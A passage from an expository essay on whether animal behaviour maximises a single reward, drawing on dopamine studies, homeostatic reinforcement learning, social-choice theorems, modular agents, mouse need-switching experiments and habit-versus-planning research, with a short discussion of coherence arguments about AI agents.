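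The firing of all 19 neurons increased with value, as the original study had found. But in 7 of them, the effect of value also depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. At the usual 5% threshold, chance should produce about one such neuron in 19, and none of 1,000 random shuffles of the data produced seven or more. Millidge and colleagues also checked whether the neurons might just be responding to certain pictures, and found that value and kind of reward explained the firing more simply. A neuron that responded to value alone was recorded on the same day as one that responded more strongly to juice, so changes in the monkey's tastes can't explain the difference between them.

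Both teams' conclusions can be true, because every neuron carried some information about overall value and some also carried information about the kind of reward. Millidge and colleagues stress that the data come from only 19 neurons in a single monkey. They also cite similar findings in other animals, including mammals in which some dopamine neurons prefer food and others prefer water, and insects in which different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli.

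### Many signals, and what they would teach

Dopamine neurons also respond to prediction errors that have little to do with reward. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, found that rats' dopamine neurons fired more when the animals got extra drops of a reward, and also when only its flavour changed. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, gave rats a chance to learn that one neutral cue followed another before either was linked to reward. Dopamine release tracked the rats' errors in predicting these cues and, later, in predicting reward. Such a signal can teach an animal which events follow which. These findings are hard to reconcile with a nativism that identifies reward with dopamine, because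 a neutral cue is not food, sex or harm. But an animal could use this knowledge to predict a single value, so the results don't settle how many values it has.

Several different error signals can together teach a single value. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* found visual responses in some dopamine neurons that fit a feature-specific model, in which each neuron calculates its error from only some features of the situation. For example, a rat might run down a corridor past a striped wall and then a dotted one, where either pattern means that juice worth 1 is coming. The reward it expects doesn't change at the boundary, but a neuron with information only about stripes registers an error of −1 when they end, and one with information only about dots registers +1 when they begin. Someone recording either neuron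 alone would see an error, although the two sum to 0, as the single-value theory requires.

The reward bases model of Millidge and colleagues departs further from the single-value theory. It splits reward into components, one for food, one for water and so on, and multiplies each by the strength of the current need, $m_i$. The animal learns a separate value for each component and combines them only when it acts:

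$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s), \qquad V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

Suppose a rat has learned that the left arm of a maze has a food value of 2 and the right arm a water value of 3. If its hunger is 1 and its thirst 0.2, left is worth 2 and right 0.6. If its hunger falls to 0.2 and its thirst rises to 1, left is worth 0.4 and right 3, and the rat switches to the right arm without learning anything new.

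Real rats can change direction in this way. In one experiment, they learned that one lever delivered sweet juice and another delivered extremely unpleasant salt water. When the experimenters then put them into a state that mimicked salt deprivation, which they had never experienced, the rats immediately approached the salt lever. A rat with a single stored value for each lever would have had to taste the salt again before approaching it. Planning could also explain the result, but Millidge and colleagues note that fruit flies, which have no cortex to plan with, also adjust their behaviour to their needs.

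Hunger affects how well animals learn about food. Fish that first encountered a stimulus when hungry later chose it much more often than an equally palatable one they had encountered when full. This effect is missing from the simple version of the model, in which animals learn about food equally well whether hungry or full. Millidge and colleagues therefore also multiply each error by the current need, so that hungry animals learn about food faster.

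If the animal's needs never changed, the model's separate components would add up to exactly the same values as ordinary temporal-difference learning. When needs do change, the model still produces a single total at each choice, but the animal learns no fixed quantity. An observer could define one by including hunger and thirst in the state, as one can with most failures of a reward function, but the brain described by the model wouldn't be maximising it. The weighted sum multiplies all future food by the rat's current hunger, so a hungry rat gives the tenth seed the same weight as the first, though it will be full after three. The rat can therefore choose well for its present needs but misjudge its later ones.

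Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found that dopamine in one part of the striatum in mice tracked the difference between the action a mouse took and the action it was predicted to take, and did not track value. A signal like this strengthens whatever the animal keeps doing. If a mouse's tendency to turn right after a certain sound starts at 0.5, and each right turn closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, the tendency reaches about 0.83 after ten turns, whether or not food follows. Action errors alone couldn't teach the mice to seek reward. They worked alongside the ordinary reward errors, which first made the right turn more likely, and repetition then made it a lasting habit.

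## Combining several drives, with and without a single target

An animal may learn many values, but it can go to only one place at a time, so some rule has to combine hunger, thirst and fear into one action. Depending on that rule, the animal's behaviour may not maximise any single quantity, even if each drive is consistent on its own.

### Fixed weights

The simplest rule multiplies each drive's reward by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a rat's food has a weight of 2 and its water a weight of 1. A path with three seeds and one sip scores 7, a path with one seed and four sips scores 6, and the rat takes the first. Its behaviour maximises one quantity, the return on the weighted sum. The rat could also learn a separate value for each need and add them up when it acts, as in the reward bases model with fixed needs. This works only if every value describes the same policy, which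 may not be the case for drives that learn separately.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that under certain assumptions a weighted sum is the only possible rule. He was writing about a society of individuals, but the proof works equally well for an animal with several drives:

1. Each drive ranks gambles in a way that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so it has a utility function.
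2. The whole animal's ranking of gambles meets them too.
3. If every drive is indifferent between two gambles, so is the animal.

By the third assumption, the animal's utility for a gamble depends only on the drives' expected utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two gambles, each drive's expected utility is the average of its values for the two, and so is the animal's. With other odds, these averages are weighted by the odds. Only a weighted sum of the drives' expected utilities, plus perhaps a constant, behaves like this for every mixture.

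The theorem can't show that an animal with several drives has a single target, because its second assumption is that the animal has one. It doesn't determine the drives' weights either. A drive's utilities have no natural unit, so doubling all of hunger's utilities and halving its weight leaves the weighted total unchanged.

The third assumption can also fail in an animal that has a single target. Suppose a rat will die unless it gets both food and water. In one gamble, heads brings food alone and tails brings water alone. In another, heads brings both and tails brings neither. Both gambles give an even chance of satisfying each drive, so neither drive gives the rat a reason to prefer one gamble to the other. But the rat certainly dies in the first and survives half the time in the second. A rat that maximised its chance of survival would choose the second, and no weighted sum of separate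 utilities for food and water would explain that preference.

### Weights that change with the body

Real animals change the weights they give food and water as their needs change. A rat may prefer water at noon, when it is thirsty, and seeds in the evening, when it is hungry. A single function fits both choices if its values depend on the state of the rat's body. For example, water could have a value of 3 and seeds a value of 1 when the rat is thirsty, and the reverse when it is hungry.

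Including the body's state no longer gives a single consistent ranking when the rat chooses for later using its present weights. Suppose the thirsty rat has to decide at noon whether it will find water or seeds in its nest in the evening, when it will be hungry but no longer thirsty. With its noon weights it chooses water, but if offered the same choice in the evening, it chooses seeds. The two choices rank the same options, for the same evening and the same hungry body, in opposite orders. An observer could make the description fit again by adding the rat's state at the time of choosing, but descriptions that are extended to fit every failure soon become trivial. A rat that predicted its evening needs would choose seeds both times.

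### Reward as a reduction in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a theory in which changing needs do produce a single target. They treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each thing the body regulates, such as glucose, water or temperature. Somewhere in this space is the setpoint, the ideal state. The total drive, which covers all the needs together, measures the distance from the body's present state $H$ to the setpoint $H^*$:

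$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces this distance:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

With $m = n = 2$, $D$ is ordinary Euclidean distance. If a rat has a food deficit of 3 and a water deficit of 4, its total drive is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$.

| What the rat removes | Total drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food deficit | 4 | 1 |
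| Water deficit | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 5 |

Removing both deficits is worth more than the two separate rewards added together. If the rat eats first, drinking is worth 4 instead of 2, so hunger had been lowering the value of water. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with experiments in which one need suppresses interest in others. For example, animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus, and hungry animals are less interested in sex.

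Real animals work harder for food when they are hungrier, but Euclidean distance doesn't capture this. If food is the only need, reducing the deficit from 4 to 3 is worth 1, and so is reducing it from 2 to 1. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make $n$ larger than $m$, and both larger than 1. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive from a single deficit is its square, so the same two steps are worth 7 and 3. This also makes the animal avoid risk, because one large deficit is worse than several small ones.

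The rat's behaviour in this theory maximises one quantity, the discounted sum of these rewards. In discrete steps, that sum can be rearranged as

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1}\gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The rat can't change $D_0$, its drive at the start, so it gets the most reward by keeping its future drive as low as possible, with the near future counting most. With $\gamma = 0.9$, eating then drinking has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and drinking then eating has 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. Drinking first is better because it reduces the larger deficit sooner.

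Without discounting, both orders have a return of 5. A plan in which the rat first becomes dangerously thirsty also has a return of 5, because the rat recovers every loss when it finally drinks. (The reward is then a potential-based shaping term with potential $-D$.) Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable. That follows only if reward is the change in drive. An animal penalised at every step for its current drive would have a reason to keep that drive low even without discounting.

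Animals act on needs they don't have yet. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, researchers gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance, which they wouldn't do if they only corrected present deficits.

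In the theory, an animal estimates how much a meal will help from its taste and smell, because digestion is too slow to provide this information. Thirsty animals in another experiment learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that sent water to the stomach through a tube. When they received water by both routes, the total amount determined when they stopped. The reward signal therefore seems to depend on the expected reduction in thirst, and satiety on the actual reduction. If the estimates are biased, maximising reward no longer keeps the body stable. Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin as the result of animals overestimating how much it will reduce their hunger.

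The theory still needs an exchange rate between food and water, which is set by the choice of units. If we measured water in units half as large, the same deficit would be 8 instead of 4. Eating would then be worth about 0.5 and drinking about 5.5. Keramati and Gutkin show how several needs could produce one target if the brain has suitable units, but their simulations don't show that the brain calculates a single distance.

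### Votes and strict priorities

Other rules don't use an exchange rate. Suppose a rat compares places two at a time and prefers whichever place more of its drives favour. It has three drives and three places to go, with these scores:

| Place | Food | Water | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Riverbank | 5 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| Burrow | 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

The meadow beats the riverbank by two drives to one, on food and safety. The riverbank beats the burrow on food and water, and the burrow beats the meadow on water and safety. The rat therefore prefers the meadow to the riverbank, the riverbank to the burrow, and the burrow to the meadow. No function can assign the three places numbers that match these preferences, because the meadow's number would have to be higher than itself.

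Adding up the same scores gives a consistent order, with the riverbank first. The sum reflects that the riverbank is much better than the meadow for water and only slightly worse for food, whereas a vote counts both differences equally. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in elections in 1785.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority votes. Suppose a rule orders any two options using only how each drive ranks those two, follows the drives whenever they all agree, and never produces a cycle, whatever the rankings. If there are at least three options, the rule must always follow the preferences of one particular drive. A rule that gives every drive some influence must therefore use more than the order of each drive's preferences or give up another of Arrow's conditions.

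Strict priority is the obvious rule of this kind. A rat might put safety first and use food and water only to break ties. This never produces a cycle, but it breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's third condition, continuity, because no amount of food could make up for even a one-in-a-billion increase in danger. Hardly any two places are equally safe, so a rat that followed the rule literally would almost never consider food and could starve in its burrow. The rat could instead treat every place below some level of danger as safe enough, but hard limits on risk can break independence, as in the earlier case of the rat and the cat.

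### Vetoes

Another rule allows a change only if it makes things worse for none of the drives. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) explains that behaviour under this rule can depend on what happened earlier. Suppose damp seeds score 3 for food and 1 for water, thin gruel scores 1 for food and 3 for water, and an empty corner scores 0 for both. A rat in the corner will move to either food. It won't then move from the seeds to the gruel, which scores lower for food, or from the gruel to the seeds, which score lower for water. Two rats with identical drives can therefore end up in different places because they found different food first.

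The rat has what Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls a preferential gap between the seeds and the gruel, which is different from indifference. Thornley distinguishes the two by slightly improving one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose a pot once it contains eleven. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Preferential gaps violate completeness. The rat's gap is very wide, since a rat at the seeds would stay there even if the gruel's water score rose from 3 to 30.

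An observer could still assign numbers consistent with every preference the rat does have, such as 0 for the corner, 1 for the seeds and 2 for the gruel. But those numbers wrongly imply that a rat at the seeds will move to the gruel, and swapping the 1 and the 2 wrongly implies that a rat at the gruel will move to the seeds.

Wentworth shows that a committee whose members each have a veto can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Each member has its own utility function, and some preferences need more members than others. The result also covers choices that depend on history, such as preferring New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" are then treated as separate states. Wentworth's main example is financial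 markets, where each trader agrees only to trades that leave them no worse off, and the market's later behaviour depends on which traders have become rich.

Wentworth suggests that such a committee fits human behaviour better than a single utility function does. But the result concerns how behaviour can be represented. It does not show that a person contains committee members, just as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show that a person contains a utility function.

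### Whether exploitation forces a single utility function

Behaviour that maximises nothing can waste resources. If the rat with voting drives had to give up a seed for each move, it would go from the meadow to the burrow, then to the riverbank and back to the meadow, and end up with three fewer seeds. *Why Subagents?* avoids this by excluding cycles. Many writers on AI go further and argue that any sufficiently capable agent will avoid every such loss, and so will behave as if it maximised expected utility. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents this argument.

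Thornley checked the theorems that people cite for this argument and found that none supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. The complete class theorem does cover strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Deriving the four conditions from losses requires separate arguments called money pumps. Each describes a series of trades that would leave an agent worse off if it violated a certain condition. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson claims to find compelling ones for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity.

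Completeness matters most, because Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions assume it. Suppose a rat has a heap of seeds. It has no preference between the heap and a dish of gruel, or between the gruel and a slightly smaller heap of seeds. It might swap its heap for the gruel, then the gruel for the smaller heap, and end up with fewer seeds than it started with.

Thornley replies that the rat's preferences allow this outcome but don't require it. The rat could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse $A^-$ after giving up $A$, and keep the gruel. Thornley proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what offers are coming, and it can work out what it would do later.

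A rat that once had $A$ and now refuses to swap $B$ for $A^-$ acts as if it preferred $B$ to $A^-$. A critic could say that this closes the gap in its preferences, but it does so only for rats with that history. A rat that never had $A$ may still swap $B$ for $A^-$, so no fixed ranking of the two fits both cases.

Wentworth has since accepted a different argument against vetoes. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, credits the argument to Nate Soares and explains it with the example of two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping.

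| Utility to | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would gain from having pepperoni instead of mushroom on some evenings, and they could arrange this by giving up their vetoes. Suppose they could swap mushroom for anchovy on 20 evenings and anchovy for pepperoni on 60. If both gave up their vetoes, David would gain 2 on each of the 20 evenings and lose 1 on each of the 60, for a net loss of 20. So they agree that John will give up his veto for certain, while a random draw will give David a one in three chance of having to give up his. On average, 20 evenings then change from mushroom to anchovy and 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. Anchovy is as common as before, and each friend gains 20.

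Wentworth and Lorell argue that any preferences with this kind of gap leave a similar gain unclaimed. Agents would therefore keep making agreements until a single utility function described what they do. They acknowledge several weaknesses. For example, the argument requires the friends to expect the same offers, and it assumes that they ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make the agreement.

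Hunger and thirst can't make agreements, but Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or training could fill in the missing preferences instead. However, evolution selects for surviving offspring, and an animal doesn't necessarily leave more of them when each drive is better satisfied. Even when it does, evolution would favour filling in the preferences only if the missed gains were common enough to outweigh the disadvantages of a brain that could capture them.

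The argument is stronger for an agent that chooses among complete plans and can pick between them at random. The possible results for its drives form a convex region. If no other plan does better for one drive without doing worse for another, the chosen plan lies on the region's outer edge. A flat line or surface touches the region there, and its slope gives a set of weights under which the plan has the highest weighted sum. An animal that planned its whole life this way would use one exchange rate throughout. If it planned each day separately, it might give up three seeds for a sip on Monday and three sips for a seed on Tuesday, losing two seeds and two sips overall even though its needs were the same on both days.

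Losses of this kind create pressure towards a single utility function, but how much depends on how often such trades arise. In a summary of Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Riley Harris lists three claims that would let us predict how future AI systems will behave: that AI will avoid exploitation, that this requires maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what expected-utility maximisers do. Bales argues that all three are false.

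### Drives that learn separately

Engineers sometimes build an agent out of modules, each with its own reward function and estimates of return. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a design in which every module outputs a value for each action, and a central arbitrator adds up the values and picks the action with the highest total. Whether the chosen actions maximise the summed reward depends on how the modules learn, even though the arbitrator's rule resembles a fixed weighted sum.

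Suppose a rat can go left or right. On the right is a dish worth 6 for food and 6 for water. On the left is a fork with food worth 10 down one branch and water worth 10 down the other, and the rat can take only one branch. If the food and water modules use Q-learning, each values "left" at 10, because each calculates that value as if the rat will then take the branch that is best for that module's own reward.

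| First move | Food module | Water module | Total | What the rat gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, modules use Q-learning | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Left, modules use Sarsa | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Right, either method | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

With Q-learning, the rat goes left and gets 10 when it could have had 12. No policy achieves a return of 20, the total, because no policy takes both branches. Each module's estimate is correct only if that module makes all the later choices.

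Sarsa, another learning rule, avoids this by updating each estimate with the action the agent actually takes next. If the rat takes each branch half the time, each module learns that "left" is worth 5 to it, and the rat goes right. Russell and Zimdars found that modules using Sarsa lead to the best policy for the summed reward, whereas modules using Q-learning don't. The modules' values still have to be in comparable units, or adding them up would make no sense.

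A modular agent can nevertheless do better in practice than a unified one. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) simulated agents that had to keep several bodily variables close to their setpoints. Some agents had a separate sub-agent for each need, while others learned from a single measure of success that combined all the needs. The modular agents met their needs better overall. They explored more without an added rule for exploration, coped better when the environment changed, and still did well as the number of needs grew.

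Dulberg and colleagues attribute this partly to exploration. A sub-agent with an urgent need pulls the whole agent towards places it would otherwise ignore, so the agent learns about them. Each sub-agent also has less to learn, because it can ignore anything that doesn't affect its own need. The results are compatible with Russell and Zimdars's, which concern the policy an agent settles on after enough experience in a fixed world. Dulberg and colleagues tested agents that were still learning, often in changing worlds. Both kinds of agent had the same overall task, and the kind that didn't learn from a single overall measure did it better, much as the best training reward in Hungry Thirsty differed from the designer's own measure.

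### Hungry and thirsty mice

Philosophers have long asked what a donkey would do if it were equally hungry and thirsty and stood midway between food and water. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, tested a version of this on 15 mice over 22 sessions. They kept the mice short of food and water, held their heads still, and placed a spout of water and a spout of salted liquid food within equally easy reach. On two thirds of trials an odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which one it got. On the other trials a different odour signalled that neither was available. A mouse made hundreds of choices in a session and stopped when it was full.

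The team considered three strategies. A mouse with a strict priority would satisfy one need completely and then the other. A mouse that always served its greater need would even out the two needs and then alternate between them. The homeostatic theory with Euclidean distance predicts this second strategy when rewards are small, because a small amount of food or water reduces the total drive most when it goes towards the larger deficit. A mouse that chose at random would show no pattern.

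Instead, the mice chose the same thing many times in a row and then suddenly switched. When hunger and thirst were about equal, they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. The run lengths fitted a constant chance of about 6% that a run would end at each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. Because this chance didn't rise as a run went on, the mice weren't simply waiting until they had had enough of one thing.

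The team measured a mouse's thirst and hunger at any moment by how much water and food it went on to take before it was full. The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more likely it was to choose water. But its previous choice predicted the next one much better than its needs did.

To test cause and effect, the researchers used light to activate thirst-sensing neurons for ten seconds at a time in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. With the same stimulation, a mouse sometimes switched to water and sometimes kept eating. When it switched, it continued to prefer water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

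In seven mice, the team also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once across many brain regions. About 20% of the neurons carried information about the next choice during the second before the odour, when the mouse didn't yet know whether food and water would be available. Their combined activity predicted the choice accurately, but much less reliably just before a switch.

Richman and colleagues explain all this with a model in which the brain's goal state moves like a ball on a surface with two hollows, one for food and one for water. Greater thirst deepens the water hollow, and drinking makes it shallower. Random noise jostles the ball, which usually stays in its hollow but occasionally crosses into the other. The mouse chooses food or water depending on which hollow the ball is in when the odour arrives. The model predicts that mice made to wait longer between choices will switch more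 often, even if their needs haven't changed, and the mice did switch more often.

The mouse doesn't choose by comparing the depths of the two hollows, although depth looks like a common measure of the two needs. If the ball is in the shallower hollow, the mouse keeps serving the lesser need until noise moves the ball. This persistence may still be useful, because food and water are usually some distance apart outside the laboratory, and an animal that changed direction after every mouthful would waste most of its time walking. Natural selection could therefore have favoured persistence, even though no part of the brain calculates the best choice at each moment. Freely moving mice showed similar runs, but the experiment doesn't establish why runs evolved.

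The runs also show that a model can fit the average and still misdescribe individual choices. When its needs are balanced, a mouse chooses water about as often as food over the session, so the noisily rational model from inverse reinforcement learning gives the two equal value. But if the mouse repeats its previous choice 90% of the time, fitting the model only to choices made just after it drank gives water a higher value than food, by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Fitting it only to choices made just after the mouse ate gives food the higher value by the same amount, though the mouse's hunger and thirst are practically unchanged.

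## Conflict between reflex, habit and planning

Even when a rat's only motive is hunger, planning, habit and Pavlovian responses can favour different actions, because each uses what the rat has learned in a different way.

### What each system stores

In a standard laboratory task, a hungry rat presses a lever, a pellet drops into a tray, and the rat puts its head into the tray and eats.

A planner stores what each action leads to and how good each outcome is. For example, pressing leads to a pellet in the tray, reaching into the tray then leads to eating, and eating is worth 1. The planner works through this chain when it chooses, to calculate the value of pressing. Researchers call this method model-based because the stored facts form a model of the task, or tree search because the chains branch.

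Researchers usually treat habit as model-free learning, which keeps only a summary of past experience. After enough pellets, pressing the lever has a stored value of 1 and reaching into the empty tray has a value of 0. Daw, Niv and Dayan call such a number a cached value in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). It doesn't record that the reward was pellets, and would be the same if the lever had delivered equally good cheese. A habit learned by policy gradient doesn't even store a value, only a tendency to press.

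Pavlovian learning attaches a value to a cue instead of an action. An animal approaches a light that predicts food without having to learn that approaching helps. Cues for something unpleasant produce withdrawal or freezing. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* compares this to a program that specifies the best action for each class of situation in advance, an approach that works until an exception arises.

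| System | What it stores | What it delivers when the animal has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Where each action leads, and how good each outcome is | A value for each action, with the expected outcome |
| Habit, as cached values | One number for each action in each state | A value for each action, without an outcome |
| Habit, as a learned policy | One weight for each action in each state | A probability for each action, without a value |
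| Pavlovian response | The value of a cue, and a built-in response to it | An urge towards one preset action, stronger for better predictions |

### Telling habit from planning

A rat pressing a lever looks the same whether it is planning or acting from habit. To tell the two apart, experimenters make the food less valuable to the rat after training, either by letting it eat its fill of pellets or by making it ill after it eats them. They then give it the lever again but deliver no pellets, because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing brings something it dislikes, and even a habit would fade.

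Once eating a pellet is worth 0, the planner's chain also gives pressing a value of 0, while the cached value of pressing stays at 1. After moderate training, real rats press much less for the devalued food, as the planner's value predicts. After long training, they keep pressing for pellets they no longer want, as the cached value predicts. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* describes this as a shift from control by the outcome to control by the stimulus.

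Long training doesn't always make behaviour insensitive to devaluation. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to it. Reaching into the tray, the action closest to the food, also remains sensitive, but the evidence is weaker because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the effect of devaluation was significant only when data from several groups of rats were pooled.

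Brain damage separates the two systems more clearly. Rats without a normal dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum learn the task more or less normally and stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. After damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained rats keep pressing after devaluation. Rats can apparently perform the task with either system alone.

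The devaluation test is better at identifying planning than habit. If a rat stops pressing the lever after the pellets lose their value, it must have connected the lever with the pellets. A rat that keeps pressing has failed to use the pellets' new value, which could happen for more than one reason. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues consider it tenuous to equate habit with model-free learning. A habit might store only how often the animal has done something before, and no value. A dopamine signal in mice similarly strengthened whatever action they kept repeating. Habits based on cached values or on repetition would both survive devaluation, but only a cached value would have been an estimate of return.

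### Acting against the reward

The overtrained rat is acting on old information and would presumably stop responding once it started receiving pellets it no longer wanted. Pavlovian responses, however, can persist while the animal experiences their consequences.

In 1968 Brown and Jenkins found that pigeons start to peck a key that lights up shortly before food arrives, although the food comes whether they peck or not. They start pecking sooner this way than when they have to peck to be fed. A year later Williams and Williams changed the arrangement so that any peck at the lit key cancelled the food on that trial. The pigeons pecked less but didn't stop, so they lost food. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, point out that food never followed these pecks, so reward for pecking can't have maintained them.

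In 1986, Hershberger rigged a cup of food to move away as a chick approached, so the chick had to walk away from it to get the food. According to *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, the chicks struggled to learn this because they couldn't suppress their tendency to approach food. The animal trainers Breland and Breland reported in 1961 that animals that had mastered dropping an object down a chute for food gradually became unable to let go of it.

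Dayan and colleagues wrote a small model of the pigeon. By ordinary learning, it acquires a value $q_N$ for not pecking and $q_P$ for pecking. It also learns $v$, the average reward that follows the light, and $v$ drives the urge to peck. The probability of not pecking is

$$P(\text{not peck}) = \sigma\big(\mu\,[(1-\omega)(q_N - q_P) - \omega v]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turned preferences into probabilities for the two-action agent, $\mu$ controls how closely choices follow the numbers, and $\omega$ is the weight of the reflex, from 0 to 1. Not pecking always brings food and pecking never does, so $q_N$ approaches 1 and $q_P$ approaches 0. The average reward $v$ settles at the share of trials on which the bird doesn't peck. With $\mu = 5$, solving the equation gives:

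| Weight of the reflex | Trials on which the pigeon eats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

The model also explains why the pigeon doesn't peck every time. Each time it pecks, it loses a meal, which lowers the value of the light and so weakens the urge to peck.

The bird in the last row still pecks on 62% of trials even though it has learned the values of both actions correctly, so more training wouldn't help. If real pigeons are similar, animals don't always maximise the reward they are working for, even after they have learned the values correctly.

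An observer could defend the claim by supposing that pecking is rewarding in itself, but adding rewards in this way would soon make the reward function a copy of the reflexes. The pigeon pecks because the light predicts food, so the reward for pecking would have to rise and fall with the expected food, and the chick would need a separate reward for walking towards cups. An observer who instead assumed that the chick was roughly rational about a single goal would do worse, concluding that it wants the food to be far away, because every step it takes moves the food further away.

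Approaching food is normally how an animal gets it, and Dayan and colleagues expect evolution to have given the reflex a high weight for this reason. A chick with a strong reflex may well eat more over its life than one that has to learn everything. This is a better defence of a single target, but it concerns what evolution selected for, and this chick's steps still don't get it more food.

These cases do not show that reflexes have a goal of their own. Animals will learn to press a lever just to switch on a light that used to come before food, and once the light is on, their Pavlovian response is to approach it. In both cases the animal treats the light as good. Dayan and colleagues conclude that the Pavlovian system can share the other systems' goals but has only a few rigid actions for pursuing them. An animal's control systems could therefore all have the same target without its behaviour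 maximising that target.

They apply the same idea to people who want to diet but eat a cream bun. The usual explanations are that people discount the future too steeply, or that an emotional system responds only to immediate rewards. They suggest that the sight of the bun may simply trigger approach. They don't claim that this explains all impatience, because people also discount steeply in hypothetical choices, where there is nothing to approach.

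### Competition by uncertainty

Something has to determine which system's action the animal carries out. Daw and colleagues proposed that, between planning and habit, it is whichever has the more certain estimate. Their model works like this:

1. For every action, each system holds a range of possible values. The variance of that range measures ignorance, not chance. If a lever pays half the time and the rat has established that exactly, the value is certain.
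2. The variance falls as the rat gains experience, but never to zero, because the task may have changed since.
3. The planner makes better use of limited experience, since one new fact immediately affects the value of every action that leads to it. But each step of the search adds some error, because the brain can't examine every branch.
4. Cached values need more experience, because news about an outcome passes back to earlier actions gradually. Reading one out adds almost no error.
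5. For each action, the brain uses the estimate with the smaller variance, even if the other is higher. It then chooses among the actions, favouring those with higher values.

Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain, so the rat is sensitive to devaluation. After long training, the value of the lever press comes from the cache, because the planner has to search two steps ahead to evaluate it. Reaching into the tray needs only one step, so the planner keeps control. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, which makes the cache's estimates less reliable relative to the planner's. The single rule that the more certain system takes control reproduces all four results, although Daw and colleagues matched only the pattern and did not try to fit exact rates of pressing.

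The rule can favour a wrong estimate if it has the lower variance. Suppose that after devaluation the planner estimates the value of pressing at 0 with a variance of 0.02, while the cached value is 1 with a variance of 0.01. The rat presses, because the rule follows the cached value. The cached value has a low variance because it was reliable throughout training, and that variance does not reflect the illness that came afterwards.

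In some experiments, devaluation affects an action only if the rat has tasted the food in its devalued condition. The standard explanation is that a planner has to learn the food's new value by tasting it. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting instead makes the planner's estimates more certain, which lets it take over from habit. If so, rats whose caching system has been disabled should stop pressing even if they have not tasted the devalued food. If they kept pressing, that would count against the theory.

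In this theory, the planning and habit systems both estimate the chance of eventually getting a reward worth having. Daw and colleagues describe them as pursuing "identical rational ends", contrary to the common idea that an impulsive system interferes with a rational one. Behaviour therefore comes close to having a single target, even though two systems control it. Each system approximates a calculation that is too large to do in full, and the animal's mistakes are errors of approximation. Pavlovian responses fit this account less well, because a pigeon may peck even when it has estimated perfectly that pecking will lose it food.

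### Counting the cost of thinking

Planning also takes time and effort, so an animal might not plan even when planning would be more accurate. Testing this requires a task in which planning improves accuracy. Most experimenters had been using the standard two-step task, but Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) found in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* that people who planned in it were no more accurate than people who didn't.

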